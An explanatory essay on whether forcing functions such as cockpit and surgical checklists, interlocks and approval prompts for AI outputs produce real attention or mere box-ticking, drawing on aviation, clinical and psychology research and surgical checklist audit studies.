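# Do forcing functions change how people think, or only produce completed steps? Evidence from checklists, safety procedures, nudges and human review of AI

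## What a forcing function is, and how to tell thinking from box-ticking

A forcing function is a design feature or rule that stops a person from continuing until they have completed a given step. An automatic car will not shift out of Park until the driver presses the brake. A surgical team has to stop before the first cut and confirm the patient, the site and the operation. An AI coding agent halts at an approval prompt until a programmer clicks yes or no. Hospitals, airlines and software firms use such steps because memory and good intentions fail. Often the step matters less than the attention that should come with it, and people can tick a box or say "checked" with almost no attention. The evidence on whether required steps change how people attend, reason and decide depends a good deal on what researchers choose to measure.

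### Steps that constrain an action

The term "forcing function" comes from design. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Donald Norman describes forcing functions as physical constraints that make a failure at one stage block the next, and he borrows three types from safety engineering. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. For example, a microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door. Another interlock requires drivers to press the brake before shifting out of Park. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course material traces it to the Audi accidents of the 1980s, when cars lurched forwards or backwards as drivers shifted out of Park. A lock-in prevents people from ending an operation too early, as when a program won't close until the user saves their work or chooses not to. A lockout keeps people away from a danger. In American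 public buildings, a gate across the stairs at ground level stops people fleeing a fire from continuing down into the basement.

These devices all work without anyone having to think. If the driver presses the brake while thinking about something else, the brake still holds the car. Norman's most everyday example is a fold-down shelf in a public toilet that blocks the cubicle door when lowered, so visitors have to pick up whatever they put on it before they can leave, even if they had forgotten it.

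People can defeat such a device. Norman mentions the dead man's switch, a spring-loaded control that stops a train or a chainsaw when the operator lets go. Some operators tied the control down or put a weight on the pedal, so designers made switches that require medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to queries. The plain switch detects only that something is pressing it, while the later versions are meant to check that the operator is awake. This begins to turn a constraint on action into a test of attention, which is much harder to build.

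### Steps whose purpose is reasoning

Physicians adopted and broadened the idea. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn to interrupt them by monitoring their own thinking (metacognition). The strategies range from universal ones to those that target a known clinical pitfall.

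Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, ranked forcing functions by degree of force. The strongest is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nurses cannot inject them by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and encouragement is weaker still. They describe cognitive forcing functions as rules that work only if the clinician consciously applies them and so has to consider alternatives. A doctor might rule out the worst case before settling on a likelier one, or search for evidence against a first impression. Croskerry and colleagues could not cite a published example of the worst-case rule.

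In this medical sense, a forcing function is a mental rule that nothing outside the doctor's head enforces. Software designers later added external enforcement, for instance a screen that withholds an AI's advice until the user has entered their own answer. According to Croskerry and colleagues, some emergency physicians already did something similar by leaving the nurse's notes unread until they had examined the patient. "Cognitive forcing function" can cover both the mental rule and the software block, because each is a required step meant to make a person reason before deciding.

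Only a step with that purpose can be hollow. Performed compliance means completing a required step, in the record or aloud, without the attention or reasoning that the step was there to produce. Nobody can press a brake pedal hollowly, but a surgeon can confirm a patient's name hollowly. Many real steps are mixtures. A mandatory reason field in a hospital ordering system constrains an action, since the order will not go through while the field is empty, and it also aims at a thought. A doctor who types a full stop has satisfied the constraint and skipped the thought. (Why repetition and routine push people that way is a matter for theory.)

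Writers on this subject usually distinguish between fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking, also called Type 1 or System 1, is automatic and intuitive. Slow thinking, called Type 2 or System 2, is deliberate and takes effort. Designers often present a cognitive forcing function as a switch from fast to slow. That description is convenient, but the two are not separate organs, and nobody can directly observe which one produced a decision. In *Clinical decision making*, the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal cases, describes clinical decisions as the product of complex interactions between the two and adds that slow thinking needs a sound base of knowledge. Croskerry and colleagues call Type 1 processing essential and say that most daily decisions involve it.

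So speed is a poor sign of thoughtlessness. An experienced pilot may spot a wrong flap setting at a glance, while a novice studies the same panel for a minute and misses it. In a 2022 blog post about "stop and think" interventions, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman made the related point that the harder cases are probably those where people do deliberate, but their beliefs steer them as if on autopilot. A required step therefore has to aim for more than slow thinking, because the person also has to notice what is wrong.

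### Two forms of checklist

Checklists are the most familiar kind of required step. They come in two main forms, which the surgeon Atul Gawande calls READ-DO and DO-CONFIRM in *The Checklist Manifesto*. With a READ-DO list, people carry out each item as they read it, as they would a recipe. With a DO-CONFIRM list, they work from memory, then stop and check that they did everything.

Airlines had both forms long before surgeons did. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) call the read-then-do form a do-list and the confirming form challenge-response. In challenge-response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then calls each item from the printed list, both verify the setting, and the other pilot announces it. This gives two layers of protection, since the check backs up the set-up and each pilot backs up the other. A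 do-list has no separate set-up to back up, and Degani and Wiener warn that a mistake can easily go unnoticed once something interrupts the sequence.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) weighs the risks the other way. In an order quoted in James Albright's pilot's guide, *Checklist Philosophy*, it judges that setting up from memory and verifying afterwards ("do-verify") carries a higher inherent risk of a missed item than reading each item first ("challenge-do-verify"). Albright's experience in a Gulfstream cockpit was consistent with this. The flying pilot would race through the set-up, then answer the list as fast as a colleague could read it, usually without looking, and the colleague was too busy reading to look either. Albright then began reading each item before doing it, while the other pilots kept to their own way, and compared the two methods. Setting up from memory took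 3 minutes 14 seconds on average, with "occasional" mistakes. Reading first took 2 minutes 55, with "rare" ones, and the department later made it the rule. These are one flight department's informal figures, and the nineteen-second difference matters little.

The scene does show a weakness in the confirming form of checklist. When the set-up is nearly always right, an answer given without looking is nearly always correct, so pilots rarely find out that they have stopped looking. With a do-list, the pilot acts and then answers, so a pilot who does nothing leaves a switch in the wrong place.

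The wording of a required reply can help a little. In *AC 120-71B* (2017), a circular on cockpit procedures, the FAA cautions that crew members may see what they expect to see, and prefers replies that give the actual setting over a generic "set" or "checked". A pilot who must say "fifteen" has to produce the number, but can do that from memory as easily as by reading the gauge.

### What each kind of evidence can show

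Researchers can look at roughly six kinds of evidence to judge whether a step made anyone think. These can be ranked, but the highest-ranked is not the closest to thought. One accident illustrates several of them. In 1988 Delta Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed just after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps or slats. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief for flight departments, notes that the crew had made the proper checklist callouts, and quotes the investigators' finding that less than a second passed between challenge and response.

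The lowest level of evidence is the completion record, meaning the tick, signature, click or log entry that marks a step as done. Managers have it because it is easy to collect and covers every case. It is good evidence that someone made the entry and weaker evidence that anyone carried out the step. It doesn't show whether a crew paid attention, since careful and careless crews leave the same record. Degani and Wiener concluded that airline managers had no way to be sure a crew would set up an aircraft properly, beyond trusting its training, experience and discipline.

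Observing the team gives better evidence. An observer in the room, or a camera, can show whether the team stopped talking, whether anyone looked at the wristband, and whether the nurse filled in the last four boxes before the operation began. The observer scores fidelity, which is how closely the step as carried out matches the step as designed. This method has two problems. First, people behave differently when someone is watching, so Degani and Wiener, who observed 72 flights from the cockpit jump seat, did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying. Second, looking at a gauge does not prove that someone read it. The FAA circular describes pilots under time pressure as "looking without seeing".

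A real check takes a minimum amount of time. Nobody can hear "flaps", find the lever, compare it with the indicator and answer in under a second, so the Delta timings come close to ruling out a real check. Taking longer doesn't show that a check was real, since a reviewer who keeps a page open for four minutes may be reading it or answering email.

Researchers can also ask people to report on their own thinking. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025), looked for a way to measure how much critical thought people put into decisions they make with a machine's help, and found no simple one. Brain recordings and pupil measurements require equipment and expertise, and they also register effort, which a person can put into the wrong thing. Questionnaires are inexpensive. They found one built for work with AI, with items such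 as "I checked the AI suggestions for errors", but nobody had validated it, and they began collecting items for a new scale. Some of these items come from research on students, which separates deep engagement from a shallow kind that is more mechanical than thoughtful.

Self-report is a weak measure because people whose attention has lapsed may not notice the lapse. Pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has got worse, according to the FAA circular. Fischer and Schraffenberger also point out that overconfident people may feel sure of a decision without having engaged with the information at all. They suggest that decision-makers could use the finished scale as a checklist for themselves, but people could fill that in without thinking too.

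Counting the errors a reviewer catches comes closest to measuring thought, because a reviewer cannot consistently reject wrong items and pass right ones without taking in something about them. In ordinary work, though, nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. In a planted-error test, the tester inserts known errors into the work and counts how many the reviewer catches. The method suits people who approve AI outputs as well as it suits proofreaders. It can make reviewers look better than they are if the planted errors are too obvious, or if reviewers suspect a test, since they will then try harder than usual.

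Fischer and Schraffenberger object to outcome-based scoring in general, because a person can reach a correct decision without any reasoning of their own. They are right about a single decision, but luck is not a plausible explanation for consistently correct decisions over hundreds of items when only someone who read the content could detect the errors.

Final outcomes such as deaths, infections and crashes are at the top of the ladder. Safety measures exist to prevent them, but they are only indirect evidence of how people think. A surgical checklist may save lives by getting an antibiotic into the patient on time, without changing how the team reasons. A step may also sharpen attention without lowering the death rate, because other safeguards were already catching the errors. Degani and Wiener had thousands of accident reports but chose not to run statistics on them, mainly because most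 reports gave the outcome but not the kind of checklist error that had contributed.

### Suspicion and discernment: an invented example

Counting caught errors can also mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 50 wrong and 950 right, under three conditions: no extra step, required step X, and required step Y. Every required step is recorded as complete.

| Condition | Wrong items rejected (of 50) | Right items rejected (of 950) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
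|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 10 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
| Step X | 20 | 190 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Step Y | 30 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.31 |

The hit rate H is the share of wrong items that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate F is the share of right items that the reviewer rejects. The last column, d' (say "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise:

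d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is −2.054. The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right items and one with a higher average for wrong items. The reviewer rejects any item whose impression of wrongness is above a cut-off. d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong has a d' of zero. Moving the cut-off raises or lowers H and F together but does not change d'.

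With no extra step, d' is −0.842 − (−2.054), or 1.21. With X it is −0.253 − (−0.842), or 0.59. With Y it is 0.253 − (−2.054), or 2.31.

Step X doubled the number of errors caught, from 10 to 20, but the reviewer now also rejects 190 good outputs. Fewer than one rejection in ten is deserved, against about one in three before, so a manager who counts only caught errors would overrate X. It made the reviewer more suspicious and also less able to tell good outputs from errors. Had the reviewer kept the original d' of 1.21 and lowered the cut-off until a fifth of the good outputs were rejected, about 32 errors would have been caught rather than 20. Step Y did make the reviewer more discerning, because it tripled the number of errors caught without changing the number of false alarms.

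When errors are rare, the percentage of correct decisions is no substitute for d', because it can be higher for someone who approves everything unread than for someone who catches some errors. Here, a person who approves all 1,000 outputs unread is right 950 times, while the reviewer with no extra step caught ten errors but is right only 941 times.

The step with the higher d' is not always the one to adopt, because d' does not account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. X catches ten more errors than no step at all, but adds 171 wrongful rejections. If a missed error does more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, X is worth having even though the reviewer's judgement got worse. d' is also imprecise in small tests. With 50 errors in the batch, catching a few more or fewer shifts it noticeably, and a reviewer who catches every error has no finite d' unless the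 analyst applies a correction.

A better d' also doesn't prove better reasoning. If step Y coloured the doubtful sentences red, the reviewer could reach 2.31 with less thought than before. The interruption itself may also account for some of the improvement. Hullman's post includes the advice that researchers should recognise when much of the benefit came from interrupting someone's decision, rather than credit the explanation or display that came with the interruption. The test for step Y is therefore to compare it with an empty pause of the same length. If the pause alone raises d' to 2.31, the content of Y added nothing to the improvement.

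## Theory: why a required step may engage thought or become routine

An empty pause and a well-chosen question can both help a reviewer catch more errors. The pause gives reviewers time to use what they already know, while the question may bring up something they had not considered. Theories of required steps similarly differ over what the person was missing when an error got through, which may have been a reminder, a break in momentum, an independent opinion or a reason to care. People can still complete a required step that doesn't provide what they were missing.

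### What a step can add

Reminders require the least effort from the people who use them. If a nurse knows that a patient needs an antibiotic before the first cut, but colleagues have called the nurse away twice, hearing the word "antibiotic" is enough to revive the intention to give it. The reminder doesn't help a nurse who wrongly believes that the patient has had the dose, or address a hazard that nobody put on the list.

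Someone partway through a familiar sequence tends to continue to the end, and a forced interruption can give them time to notice a doubt. Because the interruption provides no new information, it should help an expert more than a novice, who may have no useful doubts to notice. It also carries the risk that Degani and Wiener saw in interrupted do-lists.

Some steps make people commit to an answer before they see any advice, to reduce anchoring, the pull that a first suggestion has on later judgement. A radiologist who has already written "no fracture" has a reason to look again if the software then reports "fracture". If the radiologist and the software make the same mistake, their answers will agree and there will be no disagreement to prompt a second look.

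Having to give a reason or say a number aloud makes a person produce an answer. To do that, they must recall something about the case, but only if the right answer differs from one case to the next. "Clinically indicated" fits every patient, so a doctor can type it without recalling anything about this one. A doctor may also decide first and write the reason afterwards, which takes thought but comes too late to change the decision.

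Other steps are meant to change who speaks. A junior nurse may notice that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee and keep quiet. If someone asks the whole team a scripted question before the first cut, the nurse can object without interrupting a senior colleague. The question can work without making anyone think harder, but only if someone has already noticed the problem. Whether the nurse speaks probably depends more on how the surgeon reacted to the last objection than on the script.

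### Answering to someone

The most developed theory concerns accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability produces self-critical, even-handed thought only under particular conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about which answer they gave.

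Two of these conditions rule out easier ways of coping. People who know what the audience wants can simply agree with it, and people who have already taken a position can focus on defending it. When people can do neither, their best preparation is to think of objections an unknown critic might raise.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested this in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* by asking 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected complete anonymity. Others expected to justify their views on tape to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and the rest did so afterwards. Scorers rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1, for a one-sided view, to 7, for a view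 that relates many considerations to one another.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people did not know their audience's views, they thought in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Knowing the audience's views mostly changed their answers. People who had not yet taken a position gave more liberal opinions to a liberal listener and more conservative ones to a conservative. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock calls some of these changes "elastic-band shifts" because people return to their earlier opinions once the audience has gone.

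The gains are modest. No group's average reached 3, the score that means a person sees at least two sides of the question. Complexity is also different from accuracy. The participants gave opinions on policy, so the researchers had no wrong answers to count. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites other work in which accountability made people easier to distract with barely relevant cues.

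Still, the results complicate the case for making people commit first. A reviewer who has entered an answer and expects to defend it is in the same position as the people who scored 1.39, and may treat contrary advice as an attack. But people who took a position anonymously scored about the same as those who had not yet taken one (1.64 against 1.56), so commitment did no harm on its own. A designer could therefore keep the first answer private and hold the reviewer to account only for the final decision, although a result about the death penalty may not apply to reviewing scans or computer code.

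Most required steps at work don't meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Process accountability means that people answer for how they decided, not for how things turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that experiments on it usually leave participants guessing what a good process is. Organisations tend to publish theirs. The US intelligence community, for instance, has a directive asking for reports that express uncertainty properly and include alternative analysis where appropriate. An analyst who knows that reviewers will look for an alternative can add one after settling on a conclusion. Patil and colleagues suspect that people in this position will follow the expected procedure even if it is defective. The tone of the demand may also matter, since people react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent.

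Evidence from working professionals is mixed. *Accountable Governance* describes an experiment in which professional regulators who expected to account for their judgements recalled information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can instead push people towards whatever their group finds acceptable. It gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff are likely to favour numbers and creative staff to favour empathy and personal judgement, because their supervisors prefer those styles.

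Holding people accountable for results gives them no procedure to imitate, but it can punish them for bad luck. Holding them accountable for both process and results may work better. In the forecasting experiment in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for results alone.

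Tetlock and Mellers argue that any form of accountability can only change the mix of analysts' errors unless it improves how they process information or what information they process. Analysts who fear blame for missing a threat will raise more alarms, both true and false, but their ability to distinguish real threats from false ones (d') will not change.

### What repetition does

With repetition, people can come to complete a step without thinking about it, even though no one has decided to skip it. A practised cue triggers its response directly, so a pilot hears "flaps" and says "set". Skilled work depends on such automatic responses. But each uneventful flight strengthens the habit, and the pilot may say "set" without checking, even if the flaps are still up.

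The FAA's "looking without seeing" differs from a skipped look because the pilot does look at the gauge. A pilot who has read fifteen at that point on a thousand flights expects fifteen, and a quick glance is weak evidence against such a strong expectation. Requiring the pilot to touch the lever would address skipped looks but might not fix this problem.

Habituation is the fall in a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. It affects how people perceive the signal, whereas automatic performance affects how they reply to it. Staff who have dismissed the same warning hundreds of times may barely notice it. If habituation is the cause, changing the warning's colour or shape should restore some of the response. Researchers have tested this with brain scans and in field studies.

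Adding a second checker can make the first less careful. When two people share a duty, each may rely on the other, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. For example, someone may calculate a drug dose less carefully because a nurse will countersign it, and the nurse may trust the first signature and not redo the calculation. The chart may then have two signatures even though nobody checked the dose.

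### When a careful look is worth the effort

The cost-benefit account treats a failure to look carefully as a choice about effort rather than a habit or lapse. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) applies this account to overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong. Earlier researchers had blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust, and had found that showing people the AI's explanation did not help. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously. On this view, the explanations failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

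Five studies with a total of 731 online participants asked each person which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50 and took the most work to solve by eye. Giving the route in words ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace themselves, was no better than giving no explanation.

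Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In another of the studies, participants gave up part of their pay for an explanation, and gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

The bonus is the best evidence that people were choosing how much to engage, because only the pay changed between the two conditions. Some of the other results have a simpler explanation. In one condition, the AI's route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. They may not have chosen to engage more, because the error was easy to see.

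Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work by increasing the time or effort it takes to simply rely on the AI, though they did not test this. If they are right, a reviewer who must spend a minute on a step anyway needs little extra effort to check the AI's output properly. A prompt that takes one click to dismiss hardly changes the effort of relying on the AI.

A simple inequality shows what such a choice means for someone who reviews items all day. A careful look pays when

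p × Δ × L > c

Here p is the chance that an item contains an error, and Δ is how much a careful look raises the chance of catching it. L is the reviewer's personal loss if an error gets through, and c is the effort that a careful look takes.

In an invented example, one item in a hundred is wrong, and a careful look adds 0.5 to the chance of catching an error. A missed error costs the reviewer £200. The look takes two minutes of the reviewer's time, which at £30 an hour costs £1. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × £200, which is also £1, so the reviewer has no reason to prefer looking to not looking. Then engineers improve the system until only one item in a thousand is wrong. The benefit drops to 10p, while the cost is still £1. The step becomes routine because the system is more reliable, even though neither the step nor the reviewer has changed.

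The employer could restore the balance by raising the reviewer's stake to £2,000 or cutting the careful look to 12 seconds. Planting errors in one item in a hundred would also work, if the reviewer lost as much for missing a planted error as for missing a real one. Adding a second checker weakens the reviewer's incentive to look carefully. In the original example, a colleague who catches half of all errors reduces the value of the reviewer's own look from £1 to 50p.

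The reviewer often bears only a small part of the total loss from a missed error. Suppose each missed error also costs customers £20,000. Even at an error rate of one in a thousand, a careful look is worth £10 to the customers, ten times what it costs, but the reviewer still has no selfish reason to take it.

The maze studies kept the AI's accuracy at about 80%, so they did not test what happens as errors become rare. The inequality also assumes that reviewers know how rare errors are, but in practice most judge from experience. If one item in a thousand contains an error, about three in five reviewers will encounter no errors in their first 500 items, and they may reasonably come to think that there are none.

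### When the organisation needs the record

An organisation may want a step whether or not it makes anyone think. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the mark of a properly run organisation. Adopting these procedures brings legitimacy, which helps an organisation obtain money and gives it some protection against claims of negligence, even when the procedures don't improve the work.

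But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and an organisation that enforced them closely would slow its work and publish a record of its own failures. Meyer and Rowan think organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means keeping the procedure while the work goes on more or less separately. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid data on results and turn inspection into a ceremony. A hospital, for example, might have a written checklist policy and a monthly completion rate, but no count of how often staff caught a problem by using the checklist.

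Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. Meyer and Rowan describe workplaces where people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they think staff often get the work done through informal coordination. So a record that doesn't reflect how the work was done doesn't prove that the work was careless. Their article is theoretical, with examples from schools, hospitals and firms, and it cannot show how common decoupling is.

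Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, draw a related distinction between safety work, which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may help to prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. They divide it into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, and demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them. Physical safety work changes the workplace, such as by putting a guard on a machine. The blog post *smoke screen safety* objects that safety is none of these and means helping people tackle risk.

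Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed that safety professionals concentrate on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. Many could not state an objective for their tasks, and they found it hard to bring about physical changes. Two of the three researchers had devised these categories, so they may have been quick to see them.

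The same step can satisfy an outside party and make people think. For example, a form signed before electrical work may satisfy a client and also prompt the crew to notice a live cable. But the client needs only the signature, so a crew short of time can sign the form without checking for hazards.

### Telling the explanations apart

The automatic-performance, habituation and cost-benefit accounts all predict that people will check less carefully as errors become rarer, so finding such a decline would not show which is right. But each also makes at least one prediction that the others do not.

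| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Memory cue | The step helps only with listed items that people already know how to handle. |
| Interruption | A blank pause works as well as a question of the same length. |
| Committing first | The same advice does less harm after people have answered than before. |
| Producing content | A field that needs details of the case helps, and a field that accepts a stock phrase does not. |
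| Permission to speak | Juniors raise more objections, though they notice no more than before when tested alone. |
| Accountability | A demand for justification improves thinking before people take a position and worsens it afterwards. |
| Automatic performance | Shuffling the order of the items restores checking, even if every item looks the same as before. |
| Looking without seeing | People look straight at a wrong setting and report the usual one. |
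| Habituation | A warning that looks different gets attention again, though its meaning and the stakes are unchanged. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Taking away the second checker makes the first more careful. |
| Cost-benefit choice | Paying people more to catch errors makes them check more carefully, with no change to the step. |
| Decoupling | A redesigned step changes the paperwork but not the work, until outsiders can inspect results. |

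More than one explanation can be true of the same person at different times. The bonus in the maze studies worked on people who were still choosing whether to look, and most of them had seen only a few dozen mazes. A programmer who has approved an AI agent's requests every day for a year may click without choosing whether to look, and a bonus would then have much less effect.

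## Direct observation: what happens when a checklist is recorded as complete

Operating theatres suit direct observation because hospitals keep a record of each checklist, which researchers can compare with what the team did. Hospitals in many countries use some version of the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The team goes through its 19 items in three pauses.

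| Pause | When | What the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (7 items) | Before anaesthesia | Patient's identity, site, operation and consent; site marked; anaesthetic machine and drugs; pulse oximeter; allergies; airway risk; risk of heavy blood loss |
| Time-out (7 items) | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; patient, operation and site; antibiotics; the surgeon's, anaesthetist's and nurses' concerns; essential images on display |
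| Sign-out (5 items) | Before the patient leaves | Operation performed; instrument, sponge and needle counts; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

As Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, point out, the list mixes technical checks, such as antibiotics, with items like introductions that exist mainly to get people talking. The team should go through all of them aloud. No device stops a surgeon from cutting before the time-out, so the force comes from a rule, and often from a nurse who starts the checks and ticks the boxes. (Whether the list reduces deaths and complications is a question for outcome trials.)

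### The record and the room

At one Australian hospital, the patient notes showed 100% compliance with the checklist, but observers who watched the operations found 3.5% compliance (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021, *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*).

If compliance means completing every item, a figure that low is possible even when teams complete most of the list. A team that completes each of 19 items 84% of the time, independently of the others, will complete all 19 in fewer than 4% of operations. The average share of items completed is a less strict measure, but it can also be low. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017) found that teams in 11 other Australian hospitals completed 27% of the checklist's components on average.

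Brown and colleagues' hospital then went through four rounds of changing the process and observing the result. Staff replaced the paper list with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign across the professions, coached particular colleagues and revised the process in response to complaints and suggestions. Observed compliance rose to 63%, a large gain, but the hospital changed several things at once and had no comparison group, so nobody can say which change mattered. *SSCL adherence* (2022), a published reply, argues that the revised list was still too long. In the writer's hospital, the form had four pages and a couple of hundred entries, and staff often ticked the boxes for all three pauses at random times, sometimes before the pause had happened.

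Teams in the UK did better, but their records still overstated checklist use. Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, watched 294 operations in five hospitals. Administrative audits put checklist use at 95%, according to Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. The observers saw teams attempt a time-out in 257 operations (87%) and a sign-out in only 26 (9%). Teams communicated all the required information in 141 time-outs (48% of all operations), and the observers saw active participation in 187 (64%). Biffl and colleagues quote these results as 55% and 73% of cases, but those are percentages of attempted time-outs.

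Across the five hospitals, active participation ranged from 15% to 93% of time-outs, and full information from 15% to 83%. How often teams attempted the pauses did not depend on surgical specialty. Teams using much the same list had a real conversation in one hospital and very little in another, which suggests that local leadership and habits matter at least as much as the list's wording.

Biffl and colleagues collected 854 observations from ten Colorado hospitals. In an earlier survey, over 90% of the hospitals that replied had reported using the state's version of the checklist. The observers, usually theatre staff not involved in the operation, watched without telling the team. Nearly every team verified the patient and the procedure (95–99%), and 91% confirmed the site where that was relevant. Far fewer discussed the anaesthetist's concerns (39%), introduced themselves (30%), or mentioned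 expected blood loss (19%) or the length of the operation (16%). Observers reported that doctors participated actively 71% of the time. In 9% of cases they wrote that most of the team did not pay attention, and in 4% that the team was "just going through the motions".

Some of these omissions may be sensible. People who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and a surgeon may see nothing worth announcing about a routine hernia repair. Skipping an irrelevant item can take more thought than reciting it. But the surgeon then decides alone what is relevant, and colleagues lose a prompt to disagree. General surgeons in Colorado skipped more items than orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons did, yet observers rated them as more active participants. The same teams can therefore rank in opposite orders on completion and participation.

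Biffl and colleagues also describe a study by Levy and colleagues in which the pre-incision checks were recorded as complete every time, but teams had either skipped most of the individual items or not addressed them as designed.

Reviews find a similar pattern across hospitals. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, which covers 13 studies of compliance, reports that teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time and nearly always verified the patient and procedure, but completed the sign-out less than half the time. Sign-out rates varied widely, however, from 2% to 93% among the studies that Gillespie and Marshall (2015) reviewed in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*.

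### Comparing the record with video, item by item

Video lets researchers replay a checklist pause and compare what staff said aloud with what was ticked off. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues did this for 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen theatre, using the OR Black Box, which records sound, video and equipment data. The hospital's version of the list has 28 items, which appear only on the computer screen where a nurse ticks them off. The researchers counted an item as complete if at least one person said it aloud at the right time.

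By that standard, teams completed 47% of the items on average, while the records showed 89%. Every team did a sign-in and a time-out. Nurses recorded 42 sign-outs, but the video showed only 36, so at least six recorded sign-outs never took place.

| Item | Said aloud on video (of 45) | Ticked in the record (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 | 39 |
| Risk of aspiration | 30 | 31 |
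| Whether antibiotics are needed | 5 | 31 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |
| Essential images on display | 1 | 31 |
| Anaesthetic machine and drugs checked | 1 | 31 |
| Surgical site marked | 0 | 29 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |

Nurses ticked all five of these items in the same 31 operations and none of them in the other 14, although the number of times anyone said each item ranged from 1 to 30. Most likely, nurses ticked the five as a block or left them all blank, without considering each one.

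For the risk of aspiration, in which a patient inhales stomach contents, the record and the video agreed in only 58% of operations. Agreement would have been about 56% if nurses had placed the same number of ticks at random, so a tick gave almost no information about whether anyone in that operation had raised the risk. A manager who compared only the totals, 30 mentions on the video and 31 ticks in the record, would have concluded that the record was accurate.

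The records also omitted some checks that teams had done. Teams verified the patient's identity aloud at every sign-in, but nurses left that box empty six times.

The video score is also biased. It counts only what staff said aloud at a set moment, so the 47% understates how many physical checks took place. Staff had checked the anaesthetic machine and the pulse oximeter, but hardly ever said so. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the wound was closed, which was too early to count towards the sign-out. The score is a better measure of what the whole team had a chance to hear, which matters because colleagues can't correct a mistake that nobody says aloud.

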